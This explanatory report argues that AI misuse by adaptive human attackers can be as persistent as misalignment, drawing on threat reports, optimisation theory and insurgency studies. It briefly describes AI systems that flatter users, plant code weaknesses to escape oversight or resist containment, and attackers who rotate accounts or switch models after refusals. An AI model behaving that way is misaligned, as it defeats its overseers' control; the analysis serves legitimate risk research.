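# Human-directed AI misuse campaigns as adaptive threats

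## What does it mean to call AI misuse fire-and-forget?

People misuse artificial intelligence (AI) when they use it to do harm on purpose, for instance to break into computer networks, defraud companies or develop weapons. AI safety researchers distinguish misuse from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A common view is that misuse is like a fire-and-forget missile, which needs no guidance after launch. On this view, misused AI does its damage once and stops, while a misaligned AI keeps working against whoever tries to stop it.

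"Fire-and-forget" describes some cases of AI misuse well. Suppose a man asks an AI model to write a harmful program, releases it on the internet and never looks at it again. The program spreads until engineers fix the flaw it depends on, then stops because nobody is there to write a replacement. Now suppose a criminal gang uses the same model to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company's filter catches them. The gang notices that no one has replied, asks the model for a different kind of message and tries again. When the company warns its employees, the gang turns to one of the company's suppliers. The model is the same in both cases and learns nothing in either, but the gang can adapt because it watches the results.

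### The terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Published definitions differ in scope. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, requires that the use go against the developer's intent. This excludes a government that builds a system to oppress its citizens and then uses it as planned. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* counts every existential risk that comes from human decisions about very powerful AI, including slow institutional decay that nobody sought. This report uses a definition between these two, in which somebody must want the harm, and the developer can be the one who wants it.

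*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) observes that misuse presupposes a kind of alignment between what the AI brings about and what its malicious user wants. An AI that faithfully serves a criminal has not gone wrong in the way a misaligned one has, so the aim behind the harm is the user's.

People use "misalignment" more loosely than its definition suggests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that they apply it to behaviour ranging in seriousness from ordinary errors, such as confident false statements, to strategic efforts to get round human oversight.

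A static AI tool is a model that has no lasting aims of its own and whose weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) do not change during use. A campaign is a series of attacks that someone runs for one aim, in which later attacks can draw on earlier ones. The gang's campaign depends on a feedback loop in which the gang acts, observes the result, revises its plan and acts again. An adaptive controller is whatever observes the results of an attack and changes the next step to serve an aim. It can be a person, a group, a piece of software or an AI. The gang is the adaptive controller of its campaign, but the abandoned program has none, even if it spreads widely.

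Severity is how much harm an event would cause if it happened, as distinct from how likely it is. Martin scores AI scenarios on the two separately, from one to ten, and a scenario can score high on one and low on the other. The fire-and-forget view is about severity, so someone can hold it and still think misuse is far more likely than misalignment.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned general-purpose AI could lead to catastrophe, that aligned general-purpose AI could too because people could misuse it, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. If misuse were inherently less catastrophic than misalignment, that would be a reason to accept a higher risk of misuse in exchange for a lower risk of misalignment.

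### Carlsmith's contrast

The best-known statement of the idea that misaligned AI fights back is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which examines the argument that advanced AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith starts from the premise that capable agents that plan ahead and understand their situation have a reason to gain and keep power, since power helps with almost any objective. If people give such agents bad objectives and lose control of them, the result differs in kind from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, where the damage, however severe, "remains passive". Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it is not trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would try, with some sophistication, to undermine the people containing it.

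Two of Carlsmith's footnotes bear on misuse more directly than his main text does. In one, he grants that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imagined swarms of self-copying machines) are closer analogies than contamination because they replicate themselves. They still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. A computer virus may be very hard to remove, but it has no understanding of the engineers removing it and no plan for dealing with them, and the same is true of the abandoned program.

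In the other footnote, Carlsmith counts agent-like systems made up largely of people, such as nations, corporations and parent-teacher organisations, as "human", and adds that this need not mean innocuous. A criminal gang or an intelligence service is therefore a human agent. Unlike the virus, it has objectives, plans and a fairly good picture of the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith thinks human organisations remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a fully non-human organisation would not be. This affects how formidable and ruthless they are, but gives no reason to expect them to give up when someone blocks them.

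He contrasts misaligned AI with technology that malfunctions, not with people who misuse AI, and he says at the outset that he is examining one specific worry among many. He also discusses AI that doesn't seek power. Such a system may do a lot of harm, he writes, but the power it already has limits that harm, and by hypothesis it won't try to keep that power when people move to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

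Assuming no resistance is reasonable for a faulty system with nobody behind it. It is easy to carry that assumption over, without noticing, to a static AI tool in hostile hands, where the tool will not resist but its user might. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning helps to distinguish the tool from its user. A planner, in his sense, makes and carries out plans in pursuit of its objectives, using a model of the world. A system that merely writes out a plan on request, with no objective of its own that the plan promotes, does not qualify. When a model drafts an attack and a person carries it out, the person is the planner. The definition does not require a system to learn in use, so unchanging weights would not by themselves make an AI passive, and the absence of lasting aims matters more.

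### From accidents to misuse

Calling misuse fire-and-forget requires going from "accidents are passive" to "misuse is passive". Writers seem mostly to assume this step implicitly, as the comparisons they choose show, and they seldom argue for it.

*Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can't deal with?*, a short explainer for general readers, comes close to treating AI misuse as fire-and-forget. It says that new technologies, cultural changes and malign actors have sometimes caused great harm, but that in many cases civilisation has adapted better than expected, and none of them has ruined it irreversibly. A sufficiently powerful misaligned AI would want to prevent interference so as to make its effects permanent, and could revise its plans faster than people can follow. The explainer lists malign actors among the things society adapts to, and describes only the AI as adapting in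 response. But it claims only that malign actors haven't caused irreversible ruin so far, and they may have failed to do so despite adapting as hard as they could.

In *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compares AI misuse to nuclear weapons and misalignment to pathogens, since an AI system could copy itself as a virus does and become difficult to contain. Carlsmith, however, places pathogens among the things that lack agency. Steinhardt has in mind the use of the world's hydrogen bombs in a war, and governments at war watch what the enemy does and decide what to fire next. His analogies suggest a similar fire-and-forget picture of misuse only if the reader considers the bomb by itself, as an object that goes off once while an infection keeps going.

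Steinhardt does not conclude that misuse is a one-off event. His examples include mass surveillance, which is continuous, and he expects some of the largest risks to come from misuse and misalignment together. He suggests that an AI system used for a cyberattack like North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony could develop a general drive to infect new targets, which would spread the damage well beyond the intended target.

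Writers who focus on catastrophic misuse are even less inclined to treat it as a single act. Martin gives special attention to unusually destructive wars and expansionist totalitarian regimes, and in one of his scenarios an alliance of interest groups uses AI to amass economic power, spread propaganda and quell dissent. Whether or not such scenarios are plausible, the people in them continue to act after their first use of AI.

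### Who the adversary is

Shah and colleagues sort harms from AI by structural features, such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the remedies depend on those features. This division makes the gap in the fire-and-forget view easier to see.

| Area of risk | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI do harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile user |
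| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile AI |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | A complicated world |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact badly, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture |

Misuse and misalignment both involve an adversary, unlike mistakes. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Carlsmith's examples of a plane crash and a reactor meltdown are similar. Calling misuse fire-and-forget in effect groups it with these accidents.

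Because of this distinction, Shah and colleagues propose different ways to deal with mistakes and misuse. They think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can largely address mistakes. For misuse, they warn that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's own testers, so they recommend giving those testers extra advantages.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, makes a similar division based on who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it; in misalignment, the AI did; and in an accident, nobody in power did. Someone who wants a bad outcome can adapt to setbacks while pursuing it, but won't necessarily do so. The man who released his program and walked away was an adversary in Shah and colleagues' sense and wanted the harm in Grace's sense, but he was not an adaptive controller.

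Misalignment also varies in persistence, and some of it is as passive as contamination. Shah and colleagues use "knowing" broadly, so they count an AI as misaligned if it does harm for reasons that lie in the system or its training and that its designers would not endorse. Their examples include a system that rejects loan applications from minority groups too often, and an assistant that tends to agree with whatever its user thinks. Neither system tries to stay that way, and Shah and colleagues regard such cases as easier to identify and address. They also describe a programming system that has learned to get its code accepted instead of writing good code. Once its developers trust it, it plants a weakness that later lets it release code without oversight. Only this last system resembles the agents that worry Carlsmith. Some misuse is as persistent as the gang, so persistence doesn't separate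 misuse from misalignment.

These boundaries are not firm. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything, giving the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. Grace doubts that the categories help much with concrete scenarios. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the researcher Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

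### The argument in steps

With the missing step written in, the case for treating misuse as the less severe danger runs:

1. A static AI tool has no lasting aims, so it will not try to stop people from containing the harm it does.
2. If the AI tool in an attack will not try to defeat containment, nobody and nothing else behind the attack will. **(The objection denies this premise.)**
3. A misaligned, power-seeking AI would try to defeat containment.
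4. Other things being equal, harm is more severe when someone or something is trying to defeat containment.
5. Therefore, other things being equal, a catastrophe from the misuse of a static AI tool is less severe than one from a misaligned, power-seeking AI.

Premise 2 is true of the man who walked away but not of the gang. Someone who rejects it can still accept all the other premises, and will rely on the fourth, because if an adversary who works against containment makes harm more severe, a human adversary should do so too. How much more severe depends on the adversary's abilities. A gang may be slow or short of money, and it may lack what Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls reload, the ability to repeat an attack soon after the first. Rejecting premise 2 therefore blocks the conclusion, but it does not establish that misuse and misalignment are equally severe.

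## How can a person make an unchanging AI tool part of an adaptive threat?

Given the same prompt, a model whose weights do not change always assigns the same probabilities to the possible outputs. But the gang changes the prompt based on what happened to the previous batch of emails, so the gang and the model together can act differently from one week to the next.

Computer-security specialists call a well-resourced attacker that behaves this way an *advanced persistent threat*. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as an adversary that pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it. The definition does not require any of the adversary's software to be able to learn.

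### One turn of the loop

The gang's feedback loop starts with choosing a target, such as a company that pays many invoices. If nobody replies to the emails, the gang has to diagnose why. A filter may have blocked them, the staff may have read them and grown suspicious, or the addresses may have been out of date. Each explanation calls for a different fix, so the gang revises its plan to fit the explanation it believes. If nothing works, it retargets, moving the attack to a different victim or weakness, as it did when it turned to the supplier.

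The model can help at nearly every step. It can suggest targets, write the emails and list possible reasons why nobody replied. But it has no information about the lack of replies until a person or some software includes that information in a prompt.

People directing an AI tool can easily misjudge why an attempt failed. RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study of how five violent groups learned, treats interpretation as a separate part of learning. A group needs enough knowledge to make sense of new information, enough time to think it through, and enough open-mindedness to notice that an approach is failing. The study counts a change as learning only if it improves the group's performance. A gang that blames an email filter when its own clumsy story gave it away will change its emails without improving its results.

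OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes operators who noticed some of their faults and missed others. The operators, whose targets matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, used ChatGPT to fix code and write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving attackers access). They often asked it to adjust the tone, use regional vocabulary or mention particular institutions, but they left implausible contact details in the signatures. OpenAI saw no sign that the model gave them abilities beyond well-documented public techniques. The likely benefits were fewer language errors, faster routine coding and quicker adjustments after a failure. The model probably shortened their loop time (the time one turn of the loop takes), but the operators still had to notice what was wrong.

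### Where attackers keep what they learn

Lessons have to carry over from one turn of the loop to the next, but a model with fixed weights cannot retain them. Legitimate developers face the same problem. Most AI agents (models with software that lets them carry out tasks) run on frozen models because continual retraining is costly and complicated, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), so they cannot learn from use on their own. Developers usually store the experience outside the model instead. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that most deployed agents rely on separate stores that people can inspect, because knowledge in the weights is hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update.

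The simplest place for attackers to store what they learn is their own memory. RAND found that new organisations keep their knowledge almost entirely in members' heads, where it is easy to lose, while established ones also keep it in manuals, in the way they divide up work, and in outside repositories such as the internet or allied groups. A group can hand over a blueprint or a file of saved prompts, but the operational intuition that goes into planning an attack is much harder to write down and pass on.

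Attackers can also keep what they learn in code. The Russian-speaking operator in OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation about one small improvement to a piece of malware, then abandoned the account and opened another. Each conversation therefore started with only what the operator supplied. The improvements accumulated in the code and in the operator's understanding of it, so banning an account could not erase them. However, the code-hosting provider removed the malicious download, and OpenAI detected the activity, banned the accounts, and saw no evidence that the malware had spread widely.

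A person can carry lessons between sessions more directly by saving instructions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and extort its owners, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. The criminal kept a file of instructions that gave the agent the same background in every interaction, including a cover story, preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Each new session could therefore start with whatever the criminal had chosen to keep from earlier ones. Anthropic adds that the file was only a guide and that Claude Code also made tactical and strategic decisions, so the software did some of the adapting.

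Other attackers share written records with each other. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a social media operation whose members had ChatGPT draft and polish reports on their own work. Such reports can both preserve lessons and spread them, which helps when the person who sees an attack fail isn't the one who knows how to fix it.

People can also apply what they have learned when they choose their tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. Someone who finds that one model refuses a request and another complies has learned something useful, even if it only affects which model they use next. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, roughly how actors coordinate their tools and steps, now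 separates high-risk from low-risk actors, and that technical skill no longer does.

Memory stored outside a model can greatly improve its performance. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their company's memory system on 97 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, with four attempts at each, without changing the model's weights. The baseline agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. A version that learned after each attempt whether it had passed or failed, and saved a short rule for next time, had 1.6 times the baseline's success rate. A version that also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure had 2.6 times the baseline's success rate and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved.

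Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 also each did better with the other's notes than with no notes, which suggests that an attacker who loses access to one model could take the lessons to another. But attackers work in worse conditions than these agents did. The feedback in the experiment was always accurate and the tasks stayed the same between attempts, whereas a victim may hide what happened and change its defences. A victim also doesn't send a failed attacker the correct answer, so the gain from pass-or-fail feedback is the closer guide to how much an attacker would improve.

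### Reload

Lessons help only an attacker who can try again. Danzig (2003), in *Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, used the word "reload" to explain why some attackers can quickly repeat an attack and others cannot. The organisers of the attacks of 11 September 2001 could not, because the attacks had used up hard-to-replace trained pilots who were willing to die. Their method also depended partly on surprise. Passengers on the fourth aircraft fought back, the authorities grounded airliners, and later security measures made hijacking much harder. Danzig concluded that another attack on that scale would probably need different weapons and a different approach.

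Danzig contrasted those attacks with the anthrax letters of the same autumn. The letters killed far fewer people, five in all, but he thought they had exposed a greater vulnerability, because a biological attacker can probably reload. Such an attacker may be able to stockpile or replace whatever an attack uses up. Detection tends to come late, perhaps only when victims reach hospital, which gives the attacker time to move elsewhere. The method also does not rely on surprise, since defenders may be unable to stop the next attack even if they know it is coming.

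None of these conditions depends on whether the weapon can learn, and an attack with a static AI tool can meet all of them to some degree. The ScopeCreep operator treated accounts as disposable and replaced them. A company may not notice a fraud until somebody checks the books. Surprise is the hardest condition for the gang to meet, because its trick stops working once staff are warned. The gang then has to revise its emails or find another victim, whereas the attacker in Danzig's scenario could repeat the same attack.

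Reload, the ability to attack again, is separate from the ability to learn. An attacker might repeat one method in city after city without learning anything, and the organisers of 11 September may have learned a good deal that they could not use soon. The Unabomber, an American who attacked 16 times over 18 years, had both abilities. Danzig (2009), in *A Policymaker’s Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It*, observes that the Unabomber steadily improved his bombs, although his loop was slow because his attacks were more than a year apart on average.

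Danzig's larger concern is what he calls campaign terrorism. Some terrorists attack to express anger, and for them a single act may be enough. The ones who worry him most use terror for political ends, by showing people that their government cannot protect them. A conventional attack peaks and ends, and the attackers then face retaliation. A series of attacks could instead exhaust a country's ability to respond while the attackers can still attack again. In 2009 Danzig pointed out that a city's recovery plans depend on supplies from elsewhere, and that other cities would want to keep their supplies once they had suffered an attack or expected one. A fifth attack could therefore do more harm than the first even if the attackers did the same thing each time.

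Danzig's first recommendation in 2003 was to plan for a campaign and not just an attack. Military commanders under fire learn to ask whether an attack is the first in a series, and he thought bioterrorism planners had neglected the question. He had few cases to go on and was reasoning mostly about what attackers could do. In 2009 he expected most terrorist groups to avoid biological weapons because explosives were familiar and took less time, but he still thought terrorists would more likely than not turn to biology eventually.

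### Three routes and four tries

A small example shows how much feedback helps an attacker who can reload. Suppose a target has three routes in, and exactly one is open. Each route is equally likely to be the open one, and the open route stays the same throughout. The attacker has four tries, and every try on the open route succeeds.

An attacker who fixes the whole schedule in advance has a one-in-three chance of success on each of the four tries, whichever routes they schedule, so the expected total is 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 successes. An adaptive attacker switches to the next route after a failure and stays on the same route after a success. They succeed four times if the first route is open, three times if the second is, and twice if the third is. Their expected total is (4 + 3 + 2)/3 = 3 successes, or 2.25 times as many.

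| Open route | Fixed schedule A, A, A, A | Fixed schedule A, B, C, A | Adaptive attacker, starting with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4/3 | 4/3 | 3 |

The two fixed schedules have the same average but very different risks. Trying A every time succeeds either on every attempt or on none. A schedule that covers all three routes guarantees at least one success, as does adapting to feedback. Compared with that schedule, feedback here adds repeated harm but doesn't raise the chance of a first success.

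The same holds for any number of routes. Until the first success, the adaptive attacker sees only failures, and in this example learns nothing from each one except that the route was shut. The attacker could therefore decide before starting which route to try after each failure, and that list is a fixed schedule. If a harm needs only one success, such as the release of something that then spreads by itself, a planner who tries every route without looking at the results is as likely to cause it as an attacker who watches every try. The adaptive attacker saves only effort, needing two tries on average before stopping, while the planner has to commit to three.

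Other assumptions make feedback more or less valuable.

| Version of the example | Best fixed schedule | Adaptive attacker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tries, as above | 4/3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Only one try | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Attacker can check results only once | 4/3 | 8/3 | 2 |
| Open route closes for good after one success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each failure carries a 20% chance of capture | 4/3 | 2.56 | 1.92 |

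An attacker who cannot reload has only one try, and so nothing to adapt. As the number of tries grows, the ratio rises towards three, the number of routes. Attackers do not need feedback after every try. With four tries and only one chance to check, an attacker does best to try two different routes and then look. If one of them worked, the attacker uses it for the last two tries, and if neither did, the attacker uses the third route. This averages 8/3 successes, close to the 3 from checking every time.

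If the open route closes for good after one success, perhaps because the victim finds and repairs the flaw, the best fixed schedule and the adaptive attacker both get exactly 1. The adaptive attacker can't use what it learns, because the route has closed by the time the attacker knows it was open.

If each failure carries a 20% chance of capture, which ends the campaign, the adaptive attacker reaches the second route with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.64. The expected number of successes is then (4 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.64 × 2)/3 = 2.56. The best fixed schedule for total successes puts all four tries on one route and still expects 4/3, because if that route is shut, the remaining tries would have failed even without capture. That schedule is a poor choice for someone who needs only one success, since it has a one-in-three chance of achieving it. Trying each route once gives a chance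 of about 81%, and so does adapting.

### The adaptivity gap

In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) proposed a general measure of this comparison for optimisation problems, called the adaptivity gap. It is the largest ratio, across a given class of problems, of the best adaptive policy's expected result to the best fixed policy's. The figure of 2.25 describes only one problem, so it is not an adaptivity gap. Across all versions of the example, with any number of routes and tries, the ratio has no upper limit. With a hundred routes, it approaches a hundred as the number of tries grows.

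Adapting helps much less in the problem that Dean and colleagues studied. Someone packs a knapsack one item at a time, knowing each item's value but learning its exact size only after putting it in. Packing stops when an item doesn't fit. In one of their examples, the knapsack has a capacity of 1 and there are three items, each worth 1. The first has a size of 0.2 or 0.6, the second 0.8, and the third 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chances where there are two sizes. Packing them in that order is the best fixed plan, with an expected value of 1.5. A packer who checks the space left after the first item can add the second if it will fit and otherwise try the third, which raises the expected value to 1.75, a ratio of 7/6. Dean and colleagues proved that this ratio is never more than 4 for any set of items. Each item can go in only once, whereas the attacker with three routes can return to an open one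 repeatedly.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, studied how much limited feedback helps. They focused on a harsher version of the problem, in which overfilling the knapsack forfeits everything in it. In that version, looking at the results once can multiply the expected value by up to about 1.69. With unlimited looks, the maximum is between 2 and 8.47.

In other problems the gap can be small or very large. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) proves that it is exactly e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for one class of problems with diminishing returns, so a good fixed plan loses fairly little. But when the aim is to meet a requirement with the fewest resources, *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) cites a case in which the gap grows at least in proportion to the number of options. The theory therefore gives no general figure for how much more dangerous an adaptive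 attacker is. That depends on the attack, particularly on whether what the attacker learns from one attempt is still useful in the next.

### What the example leaves out

The most important omission for catastrophic harm is that real failures often rule out more than the route that was tried. Suppose one of a hundred routes in a row is open, and each failed try shows whether it lies to the left or to the right. An adaptive attacker who always tries the middle of the remaining routes will find it within seven tries, while a fixed schedule of seven tries has a 7% chance of finding it. The earlier result, that a planner who never looks does just as well, therefore holds only when each failure rules out a single route. The experiment by Tablan and colleagues is consistent with this, since the agents gained much more from seeing the correct actions than from hearing that they had failed. How much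 an attacker can learn from a failure depends on the attack and on the attacker's skill at diagnosis.

The example also gives the attacker a complete list of routes and an accurate report after every try. A real attacker may overlook the best route or mistake a decoy for a success, but may also think of new routes, perhaps with the model's help. And the example counts every success equally, so it cannot show how attacks in Danzig's campaigns compound one another.

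The example also assumes that defenders don't learn from failed attempts. In practice, a failed attempt can alert them, and they may close the open route before the attacker reaches it. An attacker who takes a week to work out what went wrong may find that the defenses have since changed, as both insurgents and the armies that fight them have found.

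## What do human attack campaigns without AI show about adaptation?

In Afghanistan, much of this contest was over improvised explosive devices (IEDs), homemade bombs that caused about half of all coalition casualties. The United States spent roughly $4 billion a year on research into defeating them and set aside $50 billion for bomb-resistant vehicles in Afghanistan and Iraq. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) used declassified military records of 94,679 IED events between 2006 and 2014 to find out whether the bombs became less effective.

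About 39% of the recorded bombs exploded, and that share did not fall significantly over time. One version of the analysis showed a small rise. The bombs that did explode harmed coalition soldiers about as often in 2014 as in 2006. The insurgents kept changing their designs. After the coalition spent $2.3 billion on equipment that jammed radio triggers, the insurgents switched to other triggers. When the coalition found a way to set off a common type of bomb before a vehicle reached it, the insurgents countered the method within about a year.

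Trebbi and colleagues treat each attack as a contest in which the insurgents' chance of success is A/(A + D), where A is the insurgents' attacking capability and D is the defenders' capability. If A is 2 and D is 3, the chance is 40%, and it stays at 40% if both double. A flat success rate is therefore consistent with a great deal of adaptation or with none. The researchers infer that the insurgents adapted because spending on defence kept rising and because they have accounts of particular changes to the bombs. They had no full record of which countermeasures the coalition used, so some of the coalition's equipment may not have worked. If they are right, adaptation made the bombs more effective, by an amount nobody can observe, than the old designs would have been, though no more effective than the bombs had been in 2006.

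### Attacks that come faster

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, studied how often attacks succeeded. The journal *Science* published a later version of the work in July 2011. They took public records of coalition deaths in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003, in both cases up to the summer of 2010, and sorted them by province. A "fatal day" was one on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in that province. The researchers then fitted the intervals between fatal days to a formula that engineers use to describe how factories speed up with practice:

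Tₙ = T₁ × n^(−b)

Here T₁ is the interval between the first two fatal days, Tₙ is the nth interval, and b measures how quickly the intervals shrink. If T₁ is 100 days and b is 0.5, the 4th interval is 100/√4 = 50 days and the 25th is 100/√25 = 20 days. If b is zero, the intervals stay the same length, and if b is negative, the attacks become rarer.

| b | 4th interval | 25th interval | Time taken by the first 25 intervals |
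|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 days | 100 days | 2,500 days |
| 0.5 | 50 days | 20 days | about 864 days |
| 1 | 25 days | 4 days | about 382 days |

In the Afghan provinces, b was scattered around 0.5, and in a few it was above 1. Provinces with a longer gap between the first and second fatal days (T₁) tended to speed up more afterwards, and the relationship was close to a straight line: b = 0.91 × log₁₀ T₁ − 1.25. If it held exactly, the curves for all the provinces would cross at around the 13th interval, which would last about 24 days in each province. Provinces that began at very different paces thus reached a similar pace after a dozen or so fatal days.

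To explain the curve, Johnson and colleagues borrowed the Red Queen from *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for species that must keep evolving because their enemies do. In the model, the insurgents are the Red Queen, the military is the "Blue King", and R is the insurgents' lead. If the military matched every insurgent advance immediately, R would stay at zero. In practice each side gains and loses ground for many reasons, so the researchers treat each change in R as a coin toss that adds or subtracts one.

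After n tosses, the typical size of the lead is √n, or about 2 after 4 tosses and 5 after 25. The model assumes that fatal days become more frequent in proportion to this lead, R, so the interval between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is the formula with b = 0.5. The value of b is 1 if the insurgents gain at every step and close to zero if the military keeps cancelling their gains. About half of all coin-toss sequences leave the military ahead, and the researchers match these sequences to the provinces that had too few fatal days to analyse.

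Each coin flip is independent of earlier ones, but the coin-flip model still produces attacks that come faster and faster, partly because it excludes the provinces where the military was ahead. An accelerating curve alone therefore cannot show that the attackers learned anything. Johnson (2011) writes in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* that the results do not depend on learning and that more insurgents, or mistakes by the military, could produce the same pattern. He was less careful in Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, where he called it the curve associated with learning.

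### Curve fitting and prediction

Johnson and colleagues also used the formula to forecast fatal days. For Kandahar, for example, they fitted the straight line to the other provinces, used Kandahar's first interval to read off a value of b, and calculated the later fatal days. The results for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah were fairly close to the actual events, sometimes over several years, and even the worst forecast for any province had the right order of magnitude. A co-author, Brian Tivnan, told the University of Vermont's *when blue king fights red queen* that the method could describe the path from the second fatal event to the fiftieth, though it might not give the date of the eleventh.

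The blog post *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my* objects that this is curve fitting presented as prediction, with almost no testing on data that the researchers had set aside. Leaving out the province in question partly answers that objection. But all the fatal days in the test had already happened, and the real test of a forecast is whether it still holds after the war changes. The forecast failed that test in Iraq, where the intervals between fatal days began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge. The researchers suggest restarting the count after such a shift, which helps only once someone has noticed the shift.

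*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, makes a more basic objection to the data. The study's 440 fatal IED attacks in Afghanistan were about 2% of the IEDs known to have exploded or been discovered there, and the figure for Iraq was about 1.4%. The data leave out failed attacks, as well as attacks on civilians and on Afghan and Iraqi forces. The missing failures matter most for a study of adaptation because attackers would learn from them. The post also criticises the researchers for not testing their model against rival explanations.

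Other critics suspected that the straight line came from recording events only by the day, which means no interval can be shorter than one day. Johnson's reply is convincing on this point, because 14 of the 16 provinces had no more than two intervals that short, and the line remained straight without those intervals.

### Learning or growth

The most developed rival explanation is that the attackers grew in number. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, analysed attacks by 910 groups between 1968 and 2008. The median time to the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth. Their version of b was about 1.

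They argue that attacks bring recruits, who form new cells that plan further attacks in parallel. Each cell works as slowly as before, but the group attacks more often. When they simulated 10,000 such groups, the wait between attacks shrank in almost the same way as in the real data. Larger groups also attacked more often. However, the size estimates gave only each group's peak membership, to the nearest power of ten, so nobody could track a group's growth from one attack to the next. Johnson objects that there are no reliable figures for insurgents in individual provinces either. The evidence favours growth over learning as the explanation for more frequent attacks, but does not rule out learning.

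More experienced groups did not carry out deadlier attacks. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed 5.1. Experienced groups killed more people in total because they attacked more often.

A group that attacks more often is still more likely to carry out a very severe attack, even if it gets no better at planning attacks. Clauset and Gleditsch found that most attacks kill few people and a very small number kill a great many, so each attack adds another small chance of a catastrophe. If that chance were 1% per attack, a group that attacked 10 times would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and a group that attacked 100 times would have about a 63% chance.

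Clauset and Gleditsch concluded that terrorism is hard to mass-produce because people have to plan each attack around a particular target. They expected this to limit even cyberterrorism unless general artificial intelligence advanced.

Wars show a related pattern on a larger scale. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) examines yearly deaths in civil and interstate wars since 1946, and finds that the largest wars grew so large because the fighting intensified over time. Models without escalation do not produce wars as large as those in history. Escalation requires people to keep fighting and commit more to the fight, but not to fight more skilfully.

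### Moving to another target

Attackers who cannot improve a method can abandon it. The best-studied case began when American airports introduced metal detectors on 5 January 1973, a measure airports elsewhere soon copied. Before the detectors, hijackers seized more than 16 aircraft a quarter worldwide.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) uses quarterly counts of different kinds of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Its statistical model relates the number of attacks of each kind to the recent numbers of every kind, so it can show one kind replacing another or several rising together. Each policy has a term in the model that switches on when the policy begins, and the size of that term is the policy's estimated effect.

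Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, estimates that after airports installed metal detectors, there were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage incidents of other kinds, including kidnappings, and 7 more assassinations. On those figures, the added attacks outnumbered the hijackings prevented, though the counts do not measure the harm each attack did. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel away from the protected buildings increased.

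Later work supports a weaker version of the finding. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates evidence on crime prevention, summarises a 2006 review that pooled five studies of airport security. The pooled estimate was about six fewer hijackings and seven more attacks of other kinds in each period, with no significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are hardly independent.

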